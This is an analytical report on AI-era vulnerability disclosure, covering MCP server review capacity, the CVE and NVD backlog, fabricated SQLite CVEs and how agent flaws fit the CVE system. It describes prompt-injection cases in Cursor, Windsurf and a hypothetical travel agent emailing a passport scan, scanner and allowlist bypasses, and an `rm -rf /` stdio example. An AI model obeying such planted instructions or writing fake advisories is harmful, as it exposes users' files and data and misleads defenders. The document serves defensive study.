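Employers report a shortage of skills more than a shortage of people. ISC2, a professional association for security staff, surveyed 16,029 practitioners and managers for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and AI was the most common need, at 41%. A third said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. In 2025, ISC2 stopped estimating how many more security workers the world needed because respondents now considered skills more important than headcount.

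The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from about 1,000 respondents, 60% of whom said their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells training in those skills, so it has an interest in this result.

Job adverts show more directly what employers want. AI skills appeared in 28.5% of security job adverts in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Senior roles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%. Employers are therefore competing for experienced people while training few newcomers who could review agents in five years.

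No source gives the number of people who can competently assess an agent. Finding 560 of them in the whole security profession looks possible, but weekly review would need 14,560 full-time specialists. That is nearly as many people as answered ISC2's survey, and all of them would have to leave their current work.

### One researcher and 414 servers

Padilla's July 2026 study of live servers suggests that manual review is the slowest step. Software did the searching and the first round of attacks, and could contact about 4,000 candidate addresses in one run. Padilla then had to read every finding that the software scored at 70 or more out of 100 and rule out innocent causes, such as a server that limits its traffic. For flaws rated high or critical, Padilla built a separate demonstration attack and ran it against the live server. Each advisory then had to be written.

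This produced 68 advisories from 414 servers in about ten weeks, or almost seven advisories a week. The study does not report how long each step took, but it suggests that confirming and reporting flaws was slower than scanning for them.

If Padilla worked 40 hours a week, the project took about an hour per server. By the formula, reviewing 21,000 servers twice a year would then take just 28 people. But that hour covers only harmless probes from outside and a closer look at the strongest results. It doesn't include reading the server's code or testing what a model does when connected to it.

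The 49 advisories still under embargo when the study appeared are weak evidence of slow repair. The embargo lasts 90 days and the project had taken about 70, so an advisory could be under embargo simply because it was recent. Padilla had not yet published repair times but noted that some developers fixed a flaw within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running.

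At the same ratio of advisories to servers, 21,000 servers would yield about 3,450 advisories. The sample does not justify this estimate, for several reasons:

- Padilla could not fully test 226 of the 640 confirmed servers and says it is impossible to put a limit on the resulting bias.
- The 21,000 are search results that nobody has confirmed as working servers. In Padilla's most productive run, using different sources, only 464 of 3,948 candidates turned out to be MCP servers.
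- An advisory covers a piece of software, whereas the 21,000 figure counts addresses, many of which may run the same software.
- The tests were deliberately mild and left out denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a server. They probably missed flaws, which would make 3,450 too low.

Padilla's finding that 41.6% of 464 servers disappeared between 21 and 24 July is just as hard to extrapolate. If servers kept disappearing at that rate, about two of the 464 would be left after a month.

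This calculation assumes that every server is equally likely to disappear in every period, but the sample mixes test servers that exist for a few hours with services that companies intend to keep running. As an extreme case, if 42% of the servers were temporary and the rest permanent, 42% would disappear in the first three days and none in the following month.

The scan of 24 July also found only 25 servers that the previous one had not. If the loss of 193 servers had been normal turnover, a similar number of new ones should have appeared, unless MCP use was falling sharply in the last week of July. Some of the missing servers had probably just failed to answer that day. To estimate a monthly turnover rate, somebody would have to check the same servers repeatedly for a month.

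### Will automation close the gap?

Supporters of automation can cite a case described by Trail of Bits, in which a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for zlib, a widely used compression library, in a single day. Such campaigns, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail, once took skilled researchers weeks to build. If AI speeds up server reviews in the same way, the hours per review could fall faster than the number of servers grows.

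AWS and Cisco describe how this might work inside a company. When a developer registers a new server, scanners check its tool descriptions and input schemas by searching them for known patterns and giving them to a language model. If the scanners find a problem, the system disables the server until an administrator has reviewed it. Otherwise, the server goes ahead without human review. The company can also schedule regular scans of its whole registry.

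With this arrangement, the amount of work depends mostly on how many servers the scanners flag. Suppose they check 21,000 servers every week and a person needs four hours to review each flagged server. If the scanners flag 2%, the work takes 58 reviewers in total. If they flag 20%, it takes 582, which is still a small fraction of 14,560.

The weakness is that no person reviews a server the scanners have passed. Trail of Bits reports that it recently bypassed five scanners for agent skills (packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do), including Cisco's. This was not a test of Cisco's MCP scanner, but it shows the risk of treating a clean scan as approval. An attacker can keep adjusting a malicious server until it passes.

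Critics of automation also argue that it only moves the shortage from finding flaws to confirming and repairing them. A review includes the time spent searching and the time spent confirming or ruling out each suspected flaw. Suppose a 20-hour review has 15 hours of searching and five suspected flaws that take an hour each. If a new tool cuts the search to one hour but reports 20 suspected flaws, the review takes 21 hours.

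This outcome is avoidable if the tool can also confirm flaws. If it settles 15 of the 20 itself, by producing a working attack or showing that none is possible, the review takes six hours. Sun and colleagues' program already produces working attacks for three kinds of flaw, for which a computer can easily recognise success. Judging that an agent should not have emailed a passport scan to a particular hotel is harder to automate.

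So far, AI does not seem to have saved security workers much time overall. When ISC2 surveyed 856 professionals in 2026, 35% said AI had reduced the time they spent on hands-on work, 32% said it had increased it, and 33% saw no change. Respondents were giving impressions of their whole jobs, so the survey is weak evidence about server reviews.

The evidence for a shortage of repair is mixed. In a survey by Seemplicity, a vendor of software for managing repairs, 61% of respondents said that at least a quarter of their findings remained unresolved. Some of those findings may be false alarms or too minor to fix. OSTIF's audits had much better results in 2025. Developers fixed all 50 flaws of medium or higher severity and about 80% of the 181 lesser ones. (This makes about 84% overall, although OSTIF claims more than 98% on its website.)

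OSTIF's auditors confirm each flaw before reporting it and then help fix it, and they work with projects that have active maintainers. Many of the servers in Padilla's study, however, belong to individual developers with no security contact. AI can write a patch for such a server in minutes, but somebody still has to accept it, release it and install it on the machines running the old version. If the developer has abandoned the project, faster scanning will only produce more unread reports.

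## Can the vulnerability reporting system absorb the findings?

The CVE list gained about 100,000 entries between January and mid-November 2026, roughly twice as many as in all of 2025. It can grow that fast because adding an entry takes little checking. Confirming that a flaw exists, identifying the affected products, writing a patch and installing it all take longer, and some of that work falls to volunteers.

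### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Suppose one developer maintains the travel planner's open-source calendar server in the evenings, and a researcher finds that its export tool can run a file name as an operating-system command. This is ordinary command injection, which CVE handles well, though it handles some agent-specific flaws less well.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a project with a single developer first needs a private way to report it. A large company usually has a security team with a published address, but here the researcher has to find the developer's email and hope for a reply. The developer then has to confirm the flaw. Only someone who knows the code can do this quickly, and the project has one such person, so reports pile up.

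Next, the researcher or the developer asks a CNA for a CVE identifier. If no other CNA covers the server, the request goes to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme for the US government. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, each record must describe the type of flaw, the supplier and the affected code. The CNA does not help with the repair, but it can reserve an identifier while details are missing, reject the request, or mark the record as disputed if the supplier objects.

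The CNA often does not test the flaw either. In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, the Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that cover other people's code trust the requester to have verified the report, because they often lack the money, software or details to reproduce the flaw.

A program copies the published record into the NVD within about an hour. NIST's analysts may then enrich it. They read the public references, assign a weakness category, add a severity score if nobody else has, and write an applicability statement, which is a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. Scanning tools compare these statements with the software a company has installed. Without an applicability statement, a company could run the vulnerable calendar server and get no alert.

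The analysts spend most of their time on applicability statements, according to the US Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The statements take longest when a product is missing from NIST's dictionary of product names, as an obscure MCP server probably would be. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE programme, wrote its own statements for seven months in 2024 and then stopped, partly because they took so long.

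The fix may need only a few lines of code, and the developer should release it before anyone publishes the flaw. Then everyone who runs the server has to install the new version. If a company hosted the server for its customers, one update would protect them all, but copies on laptops have to be updated separately, and nobody has a list of them.

### Forecasts that failed by autumn

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for 2025 was 48,150.

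Most forecasts were much lower. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) expected the total to pass 50,000. It called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible" and put the top of its 90% confidence interval near 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). The year's total passed another FIRST forecast, of 66,000, in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Later that month, experts projected 96,000 for the full year, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, but that projection was out of date about seven weeks later.

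Reporting also seems to have sped up in the autumn. Google's figures imply about 61,000 CVEs by the end of August. If those figures are comparable with the November counts, reporting then rose to about 15,000 CVEs a month, from 10,740 in August. At that pace, the year's total would exceed 120,000, which is outside FIRST's interval.

A doubling of CVEs does not mean the danger has doubled, because attackers exploit very few of these flaws. Estimates range from 0.23% (Google) to 1.4% (VulnCheck), presumably because the two companies observe different attacks or define exploitation differently. CISA's list of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the CVE list. It gained 324 entries by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* gives 245 for 2025, so the increase is 32% or 45%, depending on which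 2025 count is used.

The additional CVEs still can't be dismissed as trivial. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in 2025, or 0.26% of CVE.ICU's total for that year. In 2026 the share fell only to 0.23%, even though attackers have had less time to exploit the recent CVEs. If most of the additional CVEs were harmless, the share should have fallen by about half.

### What AI has changed

Google's exploitation figures come from its Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The paper covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026, using the group's own risk ratings instead of the usual severity scores. It distinguishes zero-days, which attackers exploit before the supplier knows about them, from n-days, for which a patch is already public.

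| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws rated high-risk | 28 | 75 |

Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. The analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare a patched program with the old version, find what changed and write an attack. The figures cannot confirm this, because it is seldom possible to tell from an attack which tools the attacker used.

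The evidence on discovery is a little better. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the flaws that analysts identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on the victim's machine. The share for other flaws was 26%. Of the AI-found flaws, 39% were low-risk, compared with 69% of the others. But researchers tend to direct AI agents at critical systems, so the difference may largely reflect which systems they examine.

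Nobody knows how many flaws AI has found. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that CVE records have no standard field for whether AI found a flaw, and that cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an identifier. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the year's growth in disclosures to AI-assisted searching. His judgement is informed, but a few suppliers, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, also account for many of the disclosures.

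The AI laboratories' own scanning programmes contribute little to the CVE count. VulnCheck credited Anthropic's programme, Glasswing, with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Knowledge Hub Media's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 2,000 unknown flaws in seven weeks. Some of those may be awaiting disclosure or be in products whose owners do not request CVEs, and others may have turned out not to be real flaws. Neither figure shows how many flaws developers have patched, which would matter most to users.

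Software for AI systems now makes up a noticeable part of the CVE list. Google's analysts counted more than 1,500 flaws in such software in the first eight months of 2026, about 2.5% of all disclosures. Of these, 782 were in orchestration frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow, which developers use to connect models and tools into agents. Attackers are known to have exploited only a handful of the 1,500, and the analysts had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure.

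### Invented flaws

On 29 July 2026, security analysts began writing to Richard Hipp, the lead developer of SQLite, a widely used database library. They had found dozens of new CVEs for SQLite, and the flaws appeared to be fictitious.

*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog checked six of the records. They built the official SQLite releases in isolated containers, ran each published attack under a tool that detects memory errors, and compared the claims with the source code. None of the attacks worked. One record cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that was 2,706 lines long in that version. Another described a repair to a file that had not changed between the two releases. JFrog then reviewed all 55 advisories from the same GitHub account and found that 54 were fabricated.

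JFrog believes a language model wrote them, partly because an AI-text detector flagged them. Such detectors make mistakes, but the missing lines of code prove that the flaws were invented.

These records had passed through several organisations. The NVD listed some as critical and CISA agreed. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, first gave one of the nonexistent flaws the maximum severity of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6. Berger says NIST's analysts used to catch such errors before their work faltered in 2024. But enrichment, as NIST describes it, involves reading public documents and does not include running the attack, so even a fully staffed team could have missed these errors.

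MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, two days after the first complaints. That was fast, but SQLite is famous and several companies had investigated the reports. An invented flaw in the calendar server might stay on the list for years because nobody would spend a day disproving it.

SQLite developer Hipp (2026) complains in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE accepts CVEs from anybody without validation but demands plenty of validation before removing one. MITRE had not contacted the SQLite team about the reports, and Hipp says the records were removed only because other organisations objected.

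A project can protect itself by becoming a CNA, which gives it control over new identifiers for its own code. According to a participant in the same discussion, this kind of nonsense is a major reason several well-known projects have done so, including the download tool curl in 2024. Hipp looked at the instructions and declined, saying, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." Another participant, who had worked near a company's CNA team, said the work is light after the application. Even so, few people who maintain an MCP server in their spare time are likely to apply.

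False CVEs also cause trouble for companies that automate repairs. Berger warns that an AI agent could fail to find the non-existent function and change other code instead.

### The National Vulnerability Database falls behind

NIST's backlog began before the 2026 surge, and AI did not cause it. The contract for the NVD's analysts lapsed in February 2024, after CISA had stopped paying about half of the database's budget. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 CVEs in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that NIST had promised to clear it by September 2024 without a plan to do so.

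Better management would have helped, but not enough to handle the volumes of 2026. NIST had never processed more than 5,000 CVEs in a month, and the inspectors estimated that a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed about 5,300 a month. Twice that many CVEs arrived in August 2026. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

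On 15 April, NIST gave up trying to enrich every CVE. It now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers have exploited, which it aims to enrich within one business day
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, a category that includes programs with high privileges or direct access to computing resources

NIST labels all other CVEs "lowest priority" and sets no date for enriching them (NIST, 2026). It also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into an unscheduled category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, and NIST will consider the request "as resources allow".

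NIST would probably not enrich the calendar server's record right away. A literal reader might classify a server that runs operating-system commands as critical software, but a NIST analyst would have to agree. Even the highest-priority group has had delays. Between February 2024 and December 2025, NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of the 226 newly exploited flaws that the inspectors checked.

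The missing severity scores may be the smaller loss, since nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVEs already include them. The scores also depend partly on who assigns them. When the inspectors had two specialists score the same flaws independently, only 8 of 69 pairs of answers matched (12%). A match required the same choice on every component of the score, so specialists whose answers didn't match could still have reached similar totals. NIST also objected that its own analysts get months of training and double-check every score. The applicability statements are harder to replace, because NIST is now the only government source for them.

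In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), with responses due by 13 October. According to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*, NIST asked which parts of vulnerability management AI could automate and which should stay under human review. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) notes that NIST also asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough.

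NIST had already started building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help with enrichment, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. Automation could plausibly clear the backlog of applicability statements, which mostly involve finding and formatting public information. It might help less with severity scores, since the inspectors also tried an AI model and found it about as inconsistent as NIST's specialists. And if the tool only reads advisories, it will enrich invented flaws as well as real ones. Catching the invented ones would require running the attacks, which takes far more work and is impossible when NIST does not have the product.

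*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* calls for structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, not just the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, and the Software Safety Institute, as a response to NIST. The US government has announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to coordinate the handling of flaws found by AI. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises for Gold Eagle are overblown, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

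### Do more findings make software safer?

SQLite provides the best argument that AI-assisted bug reports eventually taper off. After version 3.53.0 came out on 9 April, the developers received a rush of these reports. They issued three patch releases, one of them mostly to fix AI-discovered bugs. According to the blogger Voss, by August the reports had become fewer and, in the maintainer's words, "increasingly insignificant". One would expect this if a program contains a limited number of serious flaws and AI helps its developers find them first. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous transition.

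SQLite, however, has skilled maintainers and an unusually thorough test suite. For the abandoned MCP servers that Padilla found, reporting vulnerabilities faster may only inform attackers.

A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software shows how dangerous the period after disclosure can be, even with an established supplier. An AI agent from Hacktron found the flaw. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. US federal agencies normally have two weeks to fix a flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so an agency could have met that deadline and still acted too late. Keeping the flaw secret would not have been safe either, since an attacker with a similar agent could have found it.

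Faster patching helps only with n-days. Zero-days still made up about 60% of exploited flaws in 2026, according to Google's monthly averages. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, that flaws are exploited on average seven days before a patch exists. Developers could reduce this danger by using AI to find flaws before attackers do, which is a strong reason not to slow the search down.

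But patching quickly has its own risks. Microsoft released patches for 418 flaws in August 2026, only one of which attackers were already exploiting (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*). Companies install these patches in bundles, so they have far fewer than 418 updates to install, but each update can break something. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A company that tested every update for two weeks would avoid most such failures, but it would have been exposed to the attacks on BeyondTrust's software for most of that time.

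Companies can reduce this conflict by installing urgent patches first and testing the rest properly, since attackers use so few of the published flaws. This requires knowing which flaws attackers are using and whether the company has the affected product. CISA's list helps with the first. The second depends on applicability statements, which NIST no longer promises for most software, and on an inventory of every MCP server that employees have installed. If the calendar server's developer never replies, the only safe course is to uninstall the server, which a company cannot do if it does not know the server is there.

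## Which agent flaws does the reporting system fail to cover?

According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the purpose of a CVE identifier is to let different organisations be confident that they are discussing the same flaw. This works best when the flaw is in an identifiable product, users can check whether their version is affected, and the product has an owner who can release a fix. The command injection in the calendar server meets all three conditions.

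MITRE can assign an identifier without the owner's agreement, as it did for the invented SQLite flaws, and a record can exist before a fix does. But if a record lists no fix or version, users can do little except uninstall the product, and many agent flaws would produce records like that.

### Injected text, silent changes and unsafe combinations

Prompt injection can get a CVE when it exploits a mistake in an application. In Cursor, a coding program, editing certain settings files required the user's approval, but creating a new one did not. An attacker could run commands on the user's computer by hiding instructions in text that Cursor read and getting it to create an MCP settings file. Version 1.3.9 fixed this, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*. The record describes the missing approval step. After the update, the model might still follow the same hidden instructions, but it could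 no longer create the file without approval.

A report of a flaw in the model itself would be much harder to turn into a useful record. If a model follows a planted instruction in 5% of attempts, no line of code is at fault, and the next model may only lower the rate to 1%, which may or may not count as a fix. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. The software company HashiCorp offers a server that connects agents to a store of passwords and keys, and its *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes weaknesses in the underlying model. This is reasonable, since HashiCorp did not train the model, but someone whose agent misuses the server may have to report the problem to a laboratory that has never seen the server.

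The reporting system can cover hosted services, because the CVE Program has a tag for flaws that affect only an online service (*CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024*, 2024). But a CVE record would be of limited use if the travel server's operator rewrote the description of `searchFlights` on Tuesday and restored it on Thursday. Users would have no version number to check and nothing to install. The record could give the dates of the change, but only if somebody had saved the tool definitions. If the change was malicious, the owner who would receive the report is the attacker, and users would need a warning to disconnect, which is closer to a malware alert than to a CVE.

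The reporting system does not adequately cover flaws that arise only when products from different suppliers are used together. For example, a travel server might pass on a hotel listing with hidden instructions, which lead the model to request that an email server send out a passport scan. A CVE record can list several products, but each supplier can truthfully answer that its own product worked as documented. The host's developer is probably the best person to tell, because the host handles messages from both servers and could ask for approval before private files are sent. But the record would then describe a missing safeguard in that host, so people who use the same two servers with another host would not find it.

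### The command that runs before the check

The fourth difficult case is a weakness in a protocol's design, and MCP has a well-documented one. An MCP host can start a local server and exchange messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The host's settings contain a command and its arguments, such as `python` and `myapp.py`. The host passes these to one of MCP's official software development kits, which has the operating system run the command.

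In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that the kits run whatever command they receive. OX sells software security tools, including ones that detect this problem. According to its technical account, if a kit receives `rm -rf /`, which deletes files, instead of a command that starts a server, the operating system still runs it. The kit returns an error when no MCP server answers, but the files may already be gone by then.

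This is harmless when people configure their own computers, since they could type the same command themselves. It becomes dangerous when an application lets somebody else supply the command. OX found four ways for that to happen:

- **An open settings page.** LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building agents, gave a session token to anyone who asked, without a login. An attacker could then enter a command in its MCP settings. OX found 915 copies on the public internet, although LangFlow is designed for local use.
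- **A hidden option.** Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote MCP connections on its website. OX altered a request on its way to Letta so that it asked for stdio, and ran commands on the company's production servers.
- **An incomplete filter.** Flowise allowed only certain commands. One of them was `npx`, which has an option, `-c`, that runs any other command.
- **Prompt injection.** Windsurf, a coding program, read a malicious web page and added a new local server to its own settings. The attacker's command then ran without further action from the user.

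OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reported similar weaknesses in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but exploiting them required at least one approval from the user. Their developers did not count such weaknesses as vulnerabilities, even if the user did not know what the approved change contained. The need for a user's approval can therefore keep a flaw out of the public record, and of the coding programs in the advisory, only Windsurf received a CVE.

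OX says it ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, which is strong evidence that the problem is real. Its own estimates of the total exposure are much weaker evidence: more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, and over 150 million downloads. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that largely agrees with OX, lists 73 million downloads of MCP's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, for a total of 152 million. But LiteLLM and FastMCP build on MCP's code, so a single installation may count twice, and many installations never let a stranger choose the command.

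### Whose flaw is it?

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that running the command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic also made developers responsible for sanitisation, which means removing or rejecting dangerous input.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* quotes a different statement, in which Anthropic said the issue was not a valid vulnerability because the user must approve "the file change". This statement seems to be about coding programs that edit their own settings, and it would not answer the LangFlow or Letta cases. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio but did not change the kits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical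 remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic no longer governs MCP but still maintains the kits.

Hirschberg (2026) gives the best defence of Anthropic's position in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. Hirschberg, who is chief technology officer of another security company, accepts OX's findings about individual products but points out that programmers' tools have run commands from settings files for years. Jupyter, which many data scientists use, starts its programs from a file with almost the same format as MCP's. One kind of settings file for the editor VS Code can run a command without approval when a user opens a folder. Hirschberg argues that the flaw arises when untrusted input reaches the command. For example, Git runs scripts from a particular folder by design, which is not a vulnerability, but a bug that let a downloaded project write into that folder was one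 and received a CVE.

A software developer commenting under the Tom's Hardware article adds that checking the start-up command would not stop an attacker who also controls the server, because the attacker can use an innocent command and put the malicious code in the server. MCP's maintainers similarly warn in the Model Context Protocol security policy that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once the user has started it.

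OX answers that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them cannot be expected to discover the same danger separately. Its advisory gives good evidence for this, listing 12 products with CVEs for this problem and five more that other researchers had reported independently, including MCP Inspector. When so many teams make the same mistake with one interface, the interface is probably too easy to misuse, even if it works as designed.

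It is less clear that OX's proposed repairs would have worked. One was to have the kits accept only approved commands, but Flowise already did this and OX got past it in one step. LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different language models, later adopted a similar list. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run LiteLLM, list `npx`, `python` and `docker` among the approved commands. They describe no check on the commands' arguments, so the list alone might not stop the trick that worked on Flowise. LiteLLM's better protection is that only administrators can now use the pages that test a new server.

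OX also suggested that the kits refuse commands built from outside input unless the developer turns on a setting with "unsafe" in its name. This would not fix a badly written application, but it would warn the developer at the right moment. Hirschberg objected that other tools are just as dangerous, but that is a better reason to improve those tools too than to leave MCP's kits without a warning.

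### What the CVE record leaves out

MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) clearly describes the flaw in LiteLLM, which lets users add MCP servers with any command and runs that command without validation. The record also links to OX's advisory and LiteLLM's notice. But its supplier, product and version fields all contain "n/a", so a scanning tool that relies on those fields cannot match the record to an installed copy. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) shows the same gaps in the Windsurf record.

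MITRE's record gives the affected version of LiteLLM as 1.18.10, which looks like a mistake. The first stable fix was version 1.83.7, and *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers an overlapping flaw in versions from 1.74.2 up to that fix. Someone using version 1.80 could read MITRE's record and wrongly conclude that their copy was safe. MITRE also didn't publish the record until 15 July, three months after OX's advisory.

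The severity score is doubtful too. CISA gave the flaw 9.8 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no account, but Dholakia and Jaffer say the attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. Correcting that assumption lowers the score to 8.8 and the rating from "critical" to "high", which is also INCIBE's rating for CVE-2026-42271. CISA listed no known exploitation of CVE-2026-30623 in July, while Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* reports that attackers are exploiting CVE-2026-42271. The same upgrade fixes both flaws, but a company that consulted only MITRE's record might not have treated it as urgent.

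A careful CNA could correct these clerical failures, but the other omission is harder to correct. MITRE's record does not mention MCP's development kits, so nothing in it connects LiteLLM's flaw with the same flaw in Flowise, Windsurf or a product nobody has examined yet. OX's advisory lists the kits only among its rejected disclosures. It also lists LangFlow and Letta without identifiers, although OX had taken control of both. Letta has repaired its hosted service, but people who run their own copies have no CVE to look up.

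A single CVE identifier can cover a flaw in a protocol. In 2023, CVE-2023-44487 covered a weakness in HTTP/2, which browsers use to load websites, and suppliers of many web servers used the identifier to coordinate their repairs. The obstacle for MCP is disagreement over whether there is a flaw at all. Developers can use the kits safely by writing the command into their own code, which strengthens Anthropic's case for treating each unsafe application separately.

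MCP's security policy accepts reports of protocol-level vulnerabilities, and GitHub assigns their CVE identifiers as a CVE Numbering Authority. When a vulnerability reported in one SDK may affect others, the maintainers coordinate their fixes. Questions that don't belong to one project go to a Security Interest Group, which passes them to the people responsible for that part of MCP. These procedures help once the maintainers agree that something is wrong. CVE has a "disputed" label for when they don't agree, but it can only be added to an existing CVE record.

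A record for the kits would also have let suppliers say whether their products were affected. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe the CVE Program's plans for a pilot in which suppliers add their own status to existing records for components they use. A single record could have listed LiteLLM as repaired and LangFlow as vulnerable.

### Proposed remedies

Several organisations have proposed changes, but few of the proposals are reporting channels that someone with an agent flaw could use today.

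| Proposal | What would be reported | To whom | Is it operating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE guidance for AI products | Prompt injection and other flaws in AI applications | The CNA for the product | CVE is; the guidance was a draft |
| New weakness categories | Types of flaw that the present list lacks | A working group of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | Yes |
| Severity scores for agents | Nothing new; assessors score a flaw they already have | Whoever reads the assessment | As a method, separate from CVE's usual scores |
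| Cloud Security Alliance's CNA | Flaws in the Alliance's own tools | The Alliance | Yes, within that scope |
| AI companies in the CVE Program | Flaws that their researchers and models find | The supplier and the CVE Program | As a pilot |
| Flaw reporting for general-purpose AI | Harmful model behaviour, including flaws outside security | The developer, then a coordinating centre | The centre is a proposal |
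| Linux Foundation's Shared AI Findings Exchange | AI-related findings | Participants in the exchange | A draft in August 2026 |

According to the security company Zafran, the CVE Program set up an AI working group in August 2024 to decide which AI flaws should receive identifiers. The group has drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files. According to the board's minutes, the group told the programme's board that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. The playbook would make decisions about cases like Cursor's more consistent, but a model that sometimes follows instructions in a hotel listing would probably still not qualify for an identifier. The programme's current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. Wider coverage would also mean more work for CNAs, and participants at the programme's AI conference in July reported that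 their workloads had already risen sharply.

People use weakness categories to search for similar flaws. CWE, the standard list of software weaknesses, already has a category for prompt injection. According to its guidance, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, indirect injection, such as through a web page, may belong elsewhere. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) lists the Windsurf flaw as ordinary command injection. That is accurate because a command did run, but anyone who searches the prompt injection category will miss one of the clearest examples. Allowing each record to have both categories would help more than creating another one. Cisco describes how the working group turns public suggestions into new entries, so researchers can already use this route.

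The usual severity score does not account for how often an attack succeeds or what an agent can do once misled. The security organisation OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which adjusts the usual score for properties such as an agent's autonomy and access to tools. The new score could distinguish a misled agent that can only read the weather from one that can make payments. It would not have prevented the error in LiteLLM's score, which came from a wrong answer to a question already in the usual score.

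The Cloud Security Alliance's CNA initially covers only the Alliance's own tools, so someone who finds a flaw in a travel company's MCP server cannot get an identifier there. The Alliance's expertise in agents would be more useful if its CNA later covered servers that have no CNA of their own.

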